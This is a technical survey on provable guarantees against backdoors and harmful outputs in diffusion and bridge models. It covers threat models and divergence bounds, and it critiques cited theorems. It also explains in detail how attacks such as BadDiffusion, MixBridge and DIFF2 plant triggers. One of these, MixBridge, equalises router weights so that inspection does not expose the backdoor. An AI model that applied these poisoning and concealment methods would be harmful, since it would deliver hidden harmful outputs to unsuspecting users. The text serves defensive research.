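# Theoretical Guarantees against Backdoors and Harmful Outputs in Generative Models

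## Backdoors, harmful outputs and the form of a guarantee

A generative model produces new data, such as images or text, by sampling from a probability distribution that it learned from examples. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker planted in the model. The model works as users expect on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular change, called the trigger, it produces something the attacker chose in advance, such as a pornographic or copyright-infringing image. Tests on ordinary inputs cannot expose this behaviour, and tests with guessed triggers expose it only if the guess is right. A proved upper limit on the probability of harmful outputs would also hold for triggers that nobody thought of testing.

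### Diffusion models and bridge models

A diffusion model turns random noise into data in many small steps. To train one, developers first go in the opposite direction and spoil clean images with noise. Let time run from 0 (clean) to 1 (noise). A clean image $x_0$ then becomes, at time $t$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,I),$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, independent for every pixel, and the number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to almost 0. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$ the image and the noise both enter with a factor of 0.71. At the end almost nothing of the image remains.

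A neural network receives the spoiled image and the time, and learns to guess the noise. The network that minimises the average squared error of this guess also yields, up to a known factor, the score $\nabla\log p_t(x)$, which is the direction in which the density $p_t$ of noised images rises fastest. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, show that the score is the only unknown in the equation that runs the noising backwards:

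$$dx=\left[f_t(x)-\beta_t\nabla\log p_t(x)\right]dt+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,d\bar w .$$

Here $f_t$ is the known drift of the noising process, $\beta_t$ is its noise rate and $\bar w$ is fresh random noise. A sampler starts from pure Gaussian noise at time 1 and follows the equation down to time 0. Because time runs backwards, the minus sign in front of the score pushes the sample towards denser regions. If the score is exact and the sampler starts from the right distribution, the finished samples follow the data distribution.

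The training error is an average over noised training images. If noising produces some group of inputs with probability $10^{-8}$, the network can be badly wrong on that group while the average barely changes. A network with a small training error can therefore behave in almost any way on sufficiently rare inputs, and an attacker can choose a rare trigger.

A bridge model carries one data distribution to another, for example blurred images to sharp ones. Liu, Vahdat and colleagues (2023), in *I²SB*, train theirs on pairs, each with a clean image $x_0$ and its degraded version $x_1$. The intermediate image at time $t$ comes from

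$$x_t\sim N\!\left(\frac{\bar\sigma_t^2x_0+\sigma_t^2x_1}{\sigma_t^2+\bar\sigma_t^2},\ \frac{\sigma_t^2\bar\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\bar\sigma_t^2}\,I\right),$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the noise variance that accumulates between time 0 and $t$, and $\bar\sigma_t^2$ the variance that accumulates between $t$ and 1. At time 0 the formula returns the clean image and at time 1 the degraded one. Halfway, with a constant noise rate, the mean is the plain average of the two. The network learns which way the clean image lies, and generation starts from the degraded image and moves there step by step. The steps still add noise, but the starting point is now an image that somebody supplies. A guarantee that depends on a random start has no counterpart in a bridge model.

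### Triggers, utility and specificity

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants what Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, call high utility and high specificity. High utility means that the model performs about as well as a clean one while the backdoor is inactive, and high specificity means that it shows the designated behaviour once the trigger is present. One of their models generates ordinary faces from ordinary noise and a picture of a cat from noise that contains a pair of eyeglasses. The trigger $r$ in such a model shifts the distribution of the starting noise from $N(0,I)$ to $N(r,I)$. In a bridge model, the trigger can be a small patch that overwrites part of the input image, as in the attacks in *MixBridge* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

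Both properties can be stated as probabilities. Let $U$ be the set of harmful outputs. The risk of a model $M$ on an input $x$ is $\Pr[M(x)\in U]$. The clean risk is the risk on an input without a trigger, and the triggered risk is the risk on an input with one. If the attacker's target lies in $U$, an effective backdoor has a clean risk near 0 and a triggered risk near 1. A low clean risk is therefore no evidence about the triggered risk, and a theorem connecting the two requires a further assumption about how the model was produced or how it samples its outputs.

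The set $U$ is hard to specify. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) study language models that should keep to one subject. They concede that nobody can enumerate the forbidden texts, so they use a finite collection of examples instead. Other guarantees hold for every possible $U$ simultaneously, so the defender never has to specify the set.

### Three attackers

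A threat model specifies what the attacker can change and by how much. Three types of attacker recur in the literature on generative models.

The data poisoner alters or inserts at most $m$ training examples (the poisoning budget), and an honest developer does the rest of the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) defines this attacker more precisely for language models. The attacker's secret rule for what counts as a trigger may influence training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The network's architecture, its initial weights and the random numbers used in training must not depend on the rule. The attacker may even run the training, provided these conditions hold.

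The malicious trainer controls the data, the loss function and the rest of the training procedure, and then publishes the weights. In the typical case described by Chou and colleagues, a user downloads the model, checks that its image quality is as good as advertised, and accepts it. Qin and colleagues assume an attacker with the same powers over bridge models. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines the most abstract attacker of the three, who may replace a function with any other in a given class, provided the two agree on almost all inputs.

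The input-only attacker changes neither the data nor the weights, but searches for a prompt or an image that makes the model produce a harmful output. *Responsible Diffusion* (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety in diffusion models, treats these "jailbreaks" separately from backdoors. It also classifies attackers by access: a black-box attacker sees only finished images, a gray-box attacker also sees the intermediate denoising results, and a white-box attacker has the parameters and the code.

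A malicious trainer can corrupt any data that a poisoner can, so a bound against the trainer also holds against the poisoner. The converse fails because the trainer can also write the weights directly, in which case there is no corrupted data to count and a theorem whose conclusion depends on $m$ does not apply. A bound that holds for every input to a fixed system, regardless of how its weights were produced, covers both triggers and jailbreaks.

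### The statement to prove

Write $\mathcal A$ for the class of attacks in the threat model, $M_a$ for the model that results from attack $a$, $\mathcal R$ for the set of triggers and $x\oplus r$ for the input $x$ with trigger $r$ applied. The desired statement is

$$\text{for every } a\in\mathcal A,\ \text{every } r\in\mathcal R \text{ and every input } x:\qquad \Pr\left[M_a(x\oplus r)\in U\right]\le\tau .$$

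A proof of this statement is a certificate, meaning a bound that holds against every attack within the threat model. When $\tau=1$, the statement is true of any model, so the bound is vacuous.

The probability is taken over the random numbers that the sampler draws. In a diffusion model, these include the starting noise, which the trigger shifts but does not fix. Lai and colleagues also describe a deterministic sampler, in which each starting point leads to exactly one output. If an attacker could fix the starting noise in that sampler, the risk would be either 0 or 1, leaving no intermediate probability for a theorem to bound.

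A guarantee of low risk alone is too easy to obtain. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) points out that an algorithm that always abstains (never returns an output) is safe by definition. A useful theorem must also guarantee something else, such as an upper limit on how often the system abstains on clean inputs.

Small changes to "for every" greatly change what a guarantee means. Suppose a model has 100 possible triggers and 1,000 equally common input images, and an attacker has trained it to always produce a harmful output when trigger 17 appears on any of 20 particular images, and never otherwise.

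| What the bound covers | Smallest true bound |
|---|---|
| Every trigger, every image | 1 |
| Every trigger, average over images | 0.02 |
| Average over triggers and images | 0.0002 |
| No trigger | 0 |

All four numbers describe the same model. Someone who reads "the risk is at most 0.0002" and overlooks the averaging will believe the model is safe, even though the attacker, who knows the trigger and the 20 images, succeeds every time.

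The average risk also depends on when the trigger is drawn. It is 0.0002 if the trigger is drawn at random after training, but rises to 0.02 if the attacker sees the draw before training, because the backdoor will then fit that trigger.

Christiano and colleagues built their theory around this ordering. They consider a classifier with two possible answers and a defender that has to detect a trigger when it arrives. The attacker first chooses a function $f$ and a distribution of inputs. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but almost nowhere else. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must tell which pair it has received. The guarantee is therefore an average over triggers and a worst case over backdoored functions.

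Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the defender fails if the attacker may choose $f$, as well as $f^*$, after the trigger $x^*$ is drawn. Let every function in the class equal 1 at a single point and 0 elsewhere. The attacker chooses $f$ to equal 1 at $x^*$ and $f^*$ to equal 1 at some other random point. In both cases the defender sees a function that equals 1 at one random point, together with an unrelated random input, and can do no better than guess at random. Christiano and colleagues also note that an attacker who picks the trigger freely can insert an undetectable backdoor too easily, so their guarantee does not cover the "every trigger" form above.

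### Certificates, averages, hardness and measurements

Results against backdoors and harmful outputs differ in logical form, and several do not bound triggered risk.

A certificate for one input $x$ proves that no permitted attack can raise the risk on $x$ above a stated number. The defender computes this number separately for each input, and it may be vacuous for some. Emde and colleagues' "atomic" certificate instead fixes an output $y$ and limits its probability under every prompt, including prompts that an adversary optimised. Bounding the whole forbidden set would require adding up the limits for all its members, which is not feasible, so their "domain" certificate gives the largest single limit. For example, they recommend a limit of about $10^{-9}$ for a service that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year.

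That calculation is right for a single forbidden text. If the forbidden set has 1,000 texts, each with a probability at the limit of $10^{-9}$, their total probability is $10^{-6}$. At ten requests a second, or about 315 million a year, this would produce about 315 forbidden responses a year, which the certificate does not rule out.

A bound on a distribution avoids this addition because it covers every set $U$ at once. It limits how far the model's entire output distribution on a triggered input can differ from a reference, such as a clean model's distribution.

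An average-case error bound concerns typical inputs. The training error of a diffusion model and the usual error rate in learning theory are both average-case. Kaneko's definitions make such a rate informative about backdoors by stating separately how often the backdoor fails to fire on inputs with a trigger and how often it fires on inputs without one. A single overall rate can hide failures on rare triggers. If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger, a detector that misses every trigger and never raises a false alarm has an overall error of only 0.001. Kaneko also needs both rates because a model that gives the attacker's response to every input has a perfect success rate on triggers, even though its response doesn't depend on the trigger.

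A hardness result concerns what an efficient algorithm can or cannot do. For example, Kaneko proves that no efficient poisoning procedure can install a trigger rule that is computationally hard to learn. A defender can use such results to decide which goals to pursue or give up, but the results do not determine the value of $\tau$.

The attack success rate is the measured share of triggered inputs that yield the attacker's target. Qin and colleagues report an average of about 97% for a bridge model with three backdoors, counting an attack as successful if an image-similarity score passes a chosen threshold. Such a figure is enough to show that an attack works, but it is much weaker evidence for a defence. If a defended model resists the attack in all of 1,000 independent trials, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.3%, but only for that trigger, that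 attack and that distribution of inputs, all of which the attacker can change.

### Three measures of distance between output distributions

To bound a distribution, we need a measure of how much two distributions differ. Let $P$ be the output distribution on a triggered input and $Q$ the clean reference distribution, with densities $p$ and $q$.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event:

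$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|=\tfrac12\int|p-q| .$$

It follows at once that $P(U)\le Q(U)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ for every $U$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, under $P$, of the logarithm of the density ratio:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\int p\,\ln\frac pq .$$

The maximum divergence, or Rényi divergence of infinite order, replaces the average by the worst case, $D_\infty(P\|Q)=\ln\sup(p/q)$. An equivalent form, which *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) records, takes the worst case over events instead of points:

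$$D_\infty(P\|Q)=\ln\sup_A\frac{P(A)}{Q(A)},\qquad\text{hence}\qquad P(U)\le e^{D_\infty(P\|Q)}\,Q(U).$$

A maximum divergence of $\ln 2$ means that the trigger can at most double the probability of any event. Total variation distance and KL divergence give no such bound for rare events. Suppose a trigger raises the risk from $10^{-6}$ to 0.01 without changing the relative probabilities within $U$ or outside it. Harm becomes 10,000 times as likely, but the total variation distance is only just under 0.01 and the KL divergence only about 0.082. The maximum divergence is $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2.

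The table gives the largest triggered risk possible under each of three assumptions, for two values of the clean risk.

| Assumption | Clean risk $10^{-6}$ | Clean risk $10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| TV at most 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL at most 0.082 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Maximum divergence at most $\ln 2$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ | $2\times10^{-12}$ |

If the clean model's risk falls by a factor of a million, the bound on the triggered risk falls by the same factor under a limit on the maximum divergence, by a factor of about 2.5 under a limit on KL, and not at all under a limit on total variation. For common events, a limit on total variation can give the tighter bound. If the clean risk is 0.3, a total variation of 0.01 keeps the triggered risk to at most 0.31, while a maximum divergence of $\ln 2$ allows 0.6.

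van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. KL is the case of order 1, so a limit on the maximum divergence is also a limit on KL. Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, then leads from KL to total variation, though with some loss: in the example it gives 0.20 where the true distance is 0.01. Readers who compare formulas should know that van Erven and Harremoës leave out the factor ½ in total variation, which doubles their values.

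The maximum divergence is also the hardest of the three to keep finite. For two Gaussians with the same variance whose means are one standard deviation apart, the formula of van Erven and Harremoës gives a divergence of $\alpha/2$ at order $\alpha$. This is 0.5 for KL and 5 at order 10, and it grows without limit as the order increases. A smaller shift only slows the growth. Any trigger that shifts the mean of a diffusion model's starting noise, however slightly, therefore makes the maximum divergence between the triggered and clean noise infinite, so comparing the starting noise alone gives no multiplicative bound on the triggered risk.

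## How a backdoor enters a diffusion or bridge model

Training a generative model fits it to the distribution of its training examples. If some of those examples link a trigger to a harmful output, that link is part of the distribution, so a model that fits the distribution well will learn the backdoor.

### The poisoned share among triggered examples

Let each training example consist of an input and the output that belongs to it. An attacker supplies a share $e$ of the examples, and each of these pairs a triggered input with a harmful output. Among the clean examples, the trigger occurs naturally with probability $h$. Write $v$ for the share of all examples that carry the trigger and $w$ for the poisoned share among those:

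$$v=e+h(1-e),\qquad w=\frac{e}{e+h(1-e)} .$$

With $e=0.001$ and $h=0.000001$, $w$ is about 99.9%. A data set of a million examples would contain 1,000 poisoned examples and about one clean example with the trigger. A model that learned this distribution exactly would produce a harmful output on about 999 of every 1,000 triggered inputs.

The result depends heavily on how common the trigger is. For $e=0.001$:

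| Natural frequency of the trigger ($h$) | Poisoned share among triggered examples ($w$) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% |
| 0 | 100% |

An attacker who picks a trigger that never occurs in ordinary data gets $w=100\%$, however small $e$ is.

A small total variation distance from the clean distribution does not rule out a backdoor. The attacker replaced only a share $e$ of the data, so the poisoned distribution of inputs and outputs lies within total variation $e$ of the clean one. A backdoor needs even less, because changing the output on every naturally triggered input moves a probability mass of only $h$, here one millionth. A proof that a model is within 0.001 of the clean joint distribution therefore permits any behaviour on a trigger that occurs less than once in 1,000 inputs.

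Real models do not learn exactly. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between the model's joint distribution and the poisoned training distribution, with inputs drawn as in training. Triggered inputs make up a share $v$ of these, so even if the whole error falls on them, it changes the triggered risk by at most $\delta/v$. If the clean examples with the trigger have harmful outputs with probability $q$, then

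$$\Big|\,\text{triggered risk}-\big[w+(1-w)\,q\big]\Big|\le\frac{\delta}{v}.$$

This inequality gives both a lower and an upper bound on the attacker's success. For the rare trigger above and $\delta=0.0001$, the triggered risk is at least about 90%, so accurate learning guarantees the backdoor. For a trigger with $h=0.1$ and $q=0$, the same $e$ and $\delta$ give a triggered risk of at most about 1.1%. The upper bound is useful only for common triggers, and the attacker can choose a rare one.

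The lower bound is limited too, because it requires $\delta<e$ and falls to zero at $\delta=0.001$. Developers can't tell from a training loss whether their model satisfies $\delta<e$, so they need experiments to find out whether real networks learn rare triggers.

### BadDiffusion: a second noising process

To make a shift in the starting noise act as a trigger, Chou and colleagues give the network a second noising process to reverse. Their attack of 2022, BadDiffusion, was the first on diffusion models. The second process leads from the attacker's target image $x_0'$ to noise centred on $r$, an image that contains the trigger:

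$$x_t'=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0'+\left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right)r+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

At $\bar\alpha_t=1$, the poisoned sample is the target image. At $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the target has a weight of 0.71, the trigger 0.29 and the noise 0.71. At the end of the noising process, only the trigger and the noise remain.

On clean examples the network learns to guess the noise $\epsilon$, as usual. On poisoned examples it has to guess the noise plus a multiple of the trigger, which simplifies to

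$$\epsilon+\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\;r ,$$

where $1-\alpha_t$ is the variance of the noise added in a single step. Because $\alpha_t$ is close to 1, the factor in front of $r$ is nearly one half at the noisiest times. The standard sampler subtracts a small multiple of the network's guess at every step. On a triggered start it therefore removes $(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,r$ along with the noise, which is exactly the amount that the second process added in that step. The attacker need not touch the sampling code. With an exact network, noise around $r$ leads to the target image just as reliably as ordinary noise leads to ordinary images.

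Chou and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, and CelebA-HQ, a set of 256 × 256 pixel photographs of faces. They report that a poison rate of 5% is enough, and that an attacker can avoid most of the training computation by fine-tuning a clean model for a few epochs (passes through the data).

The 5% figure understates the power the attacker needs. BadDiffusion changes the noising process and the loss as well as the data, so it requires a malicious trainer. An honest developer whose data set contained the same target images would apply the ordinary noising process to them. The resulting model might occasionally produce the target from ordinary noise, but nothing in its training would connect the target with $r$.

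The construction supports a lower bound on the attacker's success for a network that has learned both processes exactly. It does not specify how close a trained network comes to that ideal. The trigger must also shift the starting noise far enough to make the two starts distinguishable, and the next section uses this requirement to derive an upper bound.

### Poisoned pairs are enough for a bridge model

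The attack is simpler on bridge models because their training data already consist of pairs, so an attacker can add pairs in which the input carries a trigger and the output is harmful. Qin and colleagues use a 32 × 32 pixel patch as the trigger on 128 × 128 pixel face images. They collect ten malicious images for each backdoor and pair each triggered input with whichever of the ten is closest to it in pixel values.

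Their Proposition 4.1 shows why the noising process needs no change. The bridge formula returns the output image $x_0$ at time 0 and the input image $x_1$ at time 1, whether the pair is clean or poisoned. Averaged over all pairs, the path therefore runs from the distribution of training inputs to the distribution of training outputs. The ordinary loss suffices, so in principle someone who can only contribute data could carry out the attack.

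The proof does not establish that triggered inputs go to malicious images, because a model can match the two end distributions without sending them there. If half the pairs were poisoned, for example, a model could send clean inputs to malicious images and triggered inputs to clean images and still match both distributions. Proposition 4.1 therefore suggests a lower bound on the attacker's success but gives no number for it, and the evidence that the trigger controls the output comes from experiments.

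In one of these, Qin and colleagues varied the poison rate for a model with a single backdoor, which replaces the person in the image with a different one. The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered inputs at a poison rate of 90%, 99.94% at 50% and 98.30% at 10%. We would expect such flat results from the calculation above, because if the patch never occurs naturally, every triggered example is poisoned, whatever the poison rate.

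Qin and colleagues call the lowest of these rates, 10%, extremely low, but it is 100 times the value of $e$ in the worked example. Their main experiments divide the data equally among four tasks, one clean and three malicious, so 75% of the pairs are poisoned. These results apply to a malicious trainer and don't show how a bridge model would respond to an attacker who can poison only a small share of the data.

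### Several backdoors in one network

An attacker may want several triggers with different targets. Qin and colleagues argue in their Theorem 4.2 that a single network handles this badly. Let $i$ run over the clean task and the backdoored ones, let $z$ stand for the images $x_0$, $x_t$ and $x_1$ together, and let $p(i\mid z)$ be the probability that they belong to task $i$. The theorem states that the trained network follows the distribution

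$$\tilde p(x_t\mid x_0)\;\propto\;\prod_i p(x_t\mid x_0,i)^{\,p(i\mid z)},$$

which is a geometric mean of the paths of the separate tasks. A one-dimensional example shows why this would hurt. Suppose that at some time the clean path is a Gaussian around 0, the backdoored path is a Gaussian around 10, and both have standard deviation 1. Their geometric mean with equal weights is a Gaussian around 5, where neither task has any use for it.

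The proof sets the derivative of the loss with respect to $x_t$ to zero. This derivative is the product of the network's Jacobian matrix, which describes how each output changes with each pixel value of $x_t$, and a weighted sum of the differences between the network's output and each task's score. Qin and colleagues assume that the Jacobian has full column rank, so the product is zero only if the weighted sum is zero. The network's output must then be the weighted average of the tasks' scores, and integrating this average yields the geometric mean.

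A network with far more parameters than the image has dimensions can still violate the rank assumption, although Qin and colleagues call the assumption plausible because of this difference in size. The Jacobian has one row and one column for each pixel value, however many parameters the network has, and the assumption fails if the network's output does not depend on one of the pixels.

The last step of the proof has a more serious flaw. It treats the weights $p(i\mid z)$ as constants during the integration, although they depend on $x_t$. For tasks with densities $p_i$ and shares $\pi_i$, the exact identity is

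$$\nabla\log\sum_i\pi_i\,p_i(x)=\sum_i\frac{\pi_i\,p_i(x)}{\sum_j\pi_j\,p_j(x)}\;\nabla\log p_i(x).$$

The weighted average of scores on the right is the score of the ordinary mixture on the left, not of a geometric mean. In the example with peaks at 0 and 10, the weight of the clean task at $x=0$ differs from 1 by about $2\times10^{-22}$, so the backdoored task has practically no influence there. A sufficiently flexible network would learn two separate peaks.

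The experiments show a conflict between tasks. In MixBridge, Qin and colleagues avoid it by training one network (an "expert") for each task and adding a router, another network that weights each expert's contribution according to the input. By default, the router gives almost all the weight to one expert, which could expose the backdoor to a user who inspects the components. They therefore add a "weight reallocation" penalty that pushes the weights towards equality.

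The following results are for sharpening faces from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. FID (Fréchet inception distance) measures image quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Attack success is the average over the three backdoors.

| Model | FID on clean inputs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Clean bridge model | 72.59 | 0% |
| One network, three backdoors | 161.35 | 60.91% |
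| Mixture without weight reallocation | 71.84 | 96.45% |
| Mixture with weight reallocation | 85.88 | 96.98% |

The single network produces much worse images and a weaker attack. Part of the difference may come from size, since each expert has 105.2 million parameters and the mixture has about four times as many as the single network. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of conflicting tasks from that of limited capacity. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied set of photographs, Qin and colleagues used experts of 552.8 million parameters to fill in missing parts of images. A single network with all three backdoors reached an attack success rate of 89.88% on this task.

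Theorem 4.2 is not a safety guarantee, even if we accept its formula. An attack can succeed even though a single network cannot serve the user and the attacker equally well, because the weights depend on the input image. On a triggered input, the weight of the backdoored task can be close to 1. The geometric mean then coincides with the backdoored path, and the triggered risk can be 1. The theorem contains no harmful set $U$ and gives no upper or lower bound on the attacker's success. It also assumes a single network, which a malicious trainer can avoid by using several, as Qin and colleagues do.

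An attacker who wants only one backdoor does not need the mixture. A single network trained on the clean task and one backdoor reached 98.31% for the changed face, 97.50% for pornographic photographs and 90.31% for pornographic drawings. The main table in *MixBridge* shows the 98.31% as 32.77%, because it averages over all three backdoors even when the network was trained on only one. The single network does produce worse outputs on clean inputs, with an FID of about 133 to 136 instead of 72.59. A user with a clean model for comparison could notice this, which is a drawback for the attacker but does not limit the triggered risk.

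### A backdoored denoiser inside a certified defence

Diffusion models are also used to defend classifiers against adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. Adversarial purification adds a little noise to each incoming image and has a diffusion model remove it, in the hope that the alteration disappears too. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on this defence through the diffusion model. The method, DIFF2, first searches for a trigger pattern that misleads a substitute classifier, then trains the diffusion model to preserve that pattern while cleaning other images as before. By default, a triggered image consists of 95% of the original and 5% of the pattern.

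The classifier got 11.6% of triggered CIFAR-10 images wrong with a clean diffusion model and 81.7% wrong with the backdoored one. Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 89.2% to 89.0%.

The second target is randomized smoothing, which comes with a proof. The defender adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most frequent answer. If the top class has probability $p_A$ and the next one $p_B$, that answer stays the same for every image within the distance

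$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the distance is about 0.64. A diffusion model that removes the noise before classification raises $p_A$ and so enlarges the radius. Certified accuracy is the share of images that receive the right answer with at least a given radius. Li and colleagues measured it on 500 CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5:

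| Diffusion model | Clean images | Triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 61.4% | 59.8% |
| Backdoored | 59.8% | 8.7% |

On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, certified accuracy on triggered images fell from 27.4% to 2.4%.

The smoothing theorem applies to any classifier, including one with a corrupted denoiser in front, so it still holds under this attack. The certificate for a clean image covers every trigger that moves the image by less than the certified radius, but DIFF2's triggers can move it further. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if these lie between 0 and 1, a 5% blend can shift the image by up to about 2.8. The certificate for the triggered image is also valid, but the prediction it guarantees may be wrong.

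For the backdoored model on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues report a certified accuracy on triggered images of 17.4% at radius 1.0, twice the 8.7% at radius 0.5. They suggest that larger perturbations disrupt the trigger. But any image certified at radius 1.0 is also certified at 0.5, so the two figures cannot describe the same smoothed classifier on the same images. This inconsistency does not affect the fall from 59.8% to 8.7%, because both of those figures are for radius 0.5.

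Li and colleagues support the attack with a theorem about a clean model. Let $q$ be the distribution of clean data and $q_r$ the same distribution shifted by the trigger. Feed the denoiser triggered images blended with noise of weight $\eta$, and call the distribution of its outputs $\hat p$. Then, they claim,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_r\|\hat p)\le J+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_1\|\rho)+F(\eta)-\mathbb E\left[\nabla\log\hat p\cdot r\right]+o(\|r\|^2).$$

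Here $J$ is the model's training loss, $q_1$ the distribution of fully noised data and $\rho$ the standard Gaussian. The term $F(\eta)$ depends only on the noise weight and vanishes as $\eta$ approaches 1. If the right-hand side is small, even a clean denoiser nearly preserves the trigger, so the attacker needs to change it only slightly.

The theorem gives an upper bound on the distance to the distribution that the attacker wants, which implies a lower bound on the attacker's success. If the divergence were 0.02, Pinsker's inequality would put the total variation distance at no more than 0.1, so an event that is certain under $q_r$ would have a probability of at least 0.9 under $\hat p$. A defender needs a proof that the two distributions stay far apart.

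Li and colleagues do not evaluate the right-hand side. $F(\eta)$ is guaranteed to be small only when noise has replaced almost the entire image, but purification adds little noise. The stated remainder is also too small. For standard Gaussian data in one dimension and a perfect model, in the limit as $\eta$ approaches 1, every explicit term on the right is 0 but the divergence on the left is $r^2/2$, which is not of smaller order than $r^2$. The remainder should be of order $\|r\|^2$. *Watch the Watchers! On the Security Risks of Robustness-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, the revised version by Li, Pang and colleagues, keeps the original remainder.

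A second theorem in the 2024 version favours the defender, showing that the KL divergence between clean and triggered images never increases as noise is added. But it gives no rate of decrease, and it does not limit what a corrupted denoiser does with the remaining difference.

DIFF2 also works for an attacker who can only poison data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a clean diffusion model in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 data that included some triggered images. The classifier then misclassified 41.5% of triggered images at a poison rate of 0.3% (150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images), 74.9% at 1% and 79.1% at 2%. The 2% result is close to the 81.7% that a malicious trainer achieves. These experiments test whether the attack causes misclassification, which takes a much smaller change to the image than replacing it with a different picture.

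### How success grows with the number of poisoned examples

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of $m$ poisoned examples on a simpler model, kernel ridge regression, which predicts a number for a new input by weighting the training examples according to their similarity to it. The paper uses kernel ridge regression as a model of very wide neural networks. Its theorems are about regression and its experiments test image classifiers, so neither covers diffusion or bridge models.

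Suppose $m$ of $n$ training examples sit at almost the same point $\zeta$ and carry the attacker's label $y$. Let $K(x,x')$ be the similarity of two inputs, equal to 1 for identical ones, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. Granziol assumes that the poisoned examples dominate the change in the prediction at the triggered input $x_0$. That change is then

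$$\Delta f(x_0)=K(x_0,\zeta)\;y\;\frac{m}{n\lambda+m}.$$

With $n\lambda=10$ and a similarity close to 1, ten poisoned examples shift the prediction by half the attacker's label, and 100 shift it by 91% of the label. The poisoned share among triggered examples, $m/(h(n-m)+m)$, has the same form, so the ridge penalty acts like additional clean examples that carry the trigger.

Under its assumptions, the formula is an equality, so it bounds the attacker's success from above and below. As $m$ grows, the prediction levels off at the attacker's label, which is complete success, so the upper bound helps the defender only while $m$ is small compared with $n\lambda$. In that range, the effect grows in proportion to $m$.

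Granziol then asks whether the defender could see the attack. One test looks for the direction in input space in which the loss curves most strongly, since a strong backdoor can leave the trigger pattern visible there. For a Gaussian similarity function with length scale $\ell$, and a distance $d$ between the triggered input and the poisoned examples, the backdoor contributes a curvature of

$$\frac{d^2}{\ell^4}\,\big(\Delta f(x_0)\big)^2 .$$

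For $\ell=1$ and $d=0.1$, the similarity is 0.995, so the attack loses only 0.5% of its effect, but the curvature is 1% of the squared effect. As $d$ shrinks, the curvature approaches zero while the attack stays effective. This result limits one method of detection but does not bound the attacker's success. Granziol found the same lag in experiments with deep networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. As the poison rate rose, attacks became effective before the trigger appeared in the direction of greatest curvature.

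As a defence, he adds a penalty on the loss's sensitivity to its input. For kernel regression, he proves that a stronger penalty strictly reduces the model's capacity to fit data and strictly increases its training error. The theorem does not bound what an attacker can still achieve.

Another theorem states that training with the penalty never increases the model's sensitivity in any direction. It is meant to show that the penalty reduces sensitivity in the directions the poison relies on. The theorem cannot be true as stated, because a linear model whose weights start at zero has no sensitivity to its input and must gain some to learn anything.

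The support for the defence is therefore mainly experimental. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, stronger penalties lowered the attack success rate, but they always lowered test performance too. Random cropping and flipping of the training images helped when combined with the penalty, but not alone. Training for 450 epochs instead of 90 recovered some of the lost training accuracy, but the poison also became more effective.

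## What random starting noise guarantees

Gaussian noise has a positive density everywhere, so any starting point that a trigger can produce in a diffusion model can also occur without one. A backdoor that fires on triggered noise must therefore also fire on ordinary noise, though perhaps very rarely. This gives a bound on the triggered risk that depends on the clean risk and the size of the trigger, but not on the model's weights. The existing theory of diffusion samplers does not provide this bound because it concerns a different quantity.

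### What convergence theorems bound

Convergence theorems state how close a sampler's outputs come to the data distribution when its score is slightly wrong. Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling is as easy as learning the score*, proved the version that much later work refines. Let $q$ be the data distribution, $\hat q$ the distribution of the sampler's outputs and $d$ the number of colour values in an image. The noising process runs for a time $T$, and the sampler reverses it in steps of length $\Delta$. Then, for some constant $C$,

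$$\mathrm{TV}(\hat q,q)\le C\left[e^{-T}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,N(0,I))}+\left(L\sqrt{d\Delta}+Lb\Delta\right)\sqrt T+\varepsilon\sqrt T\right].$$

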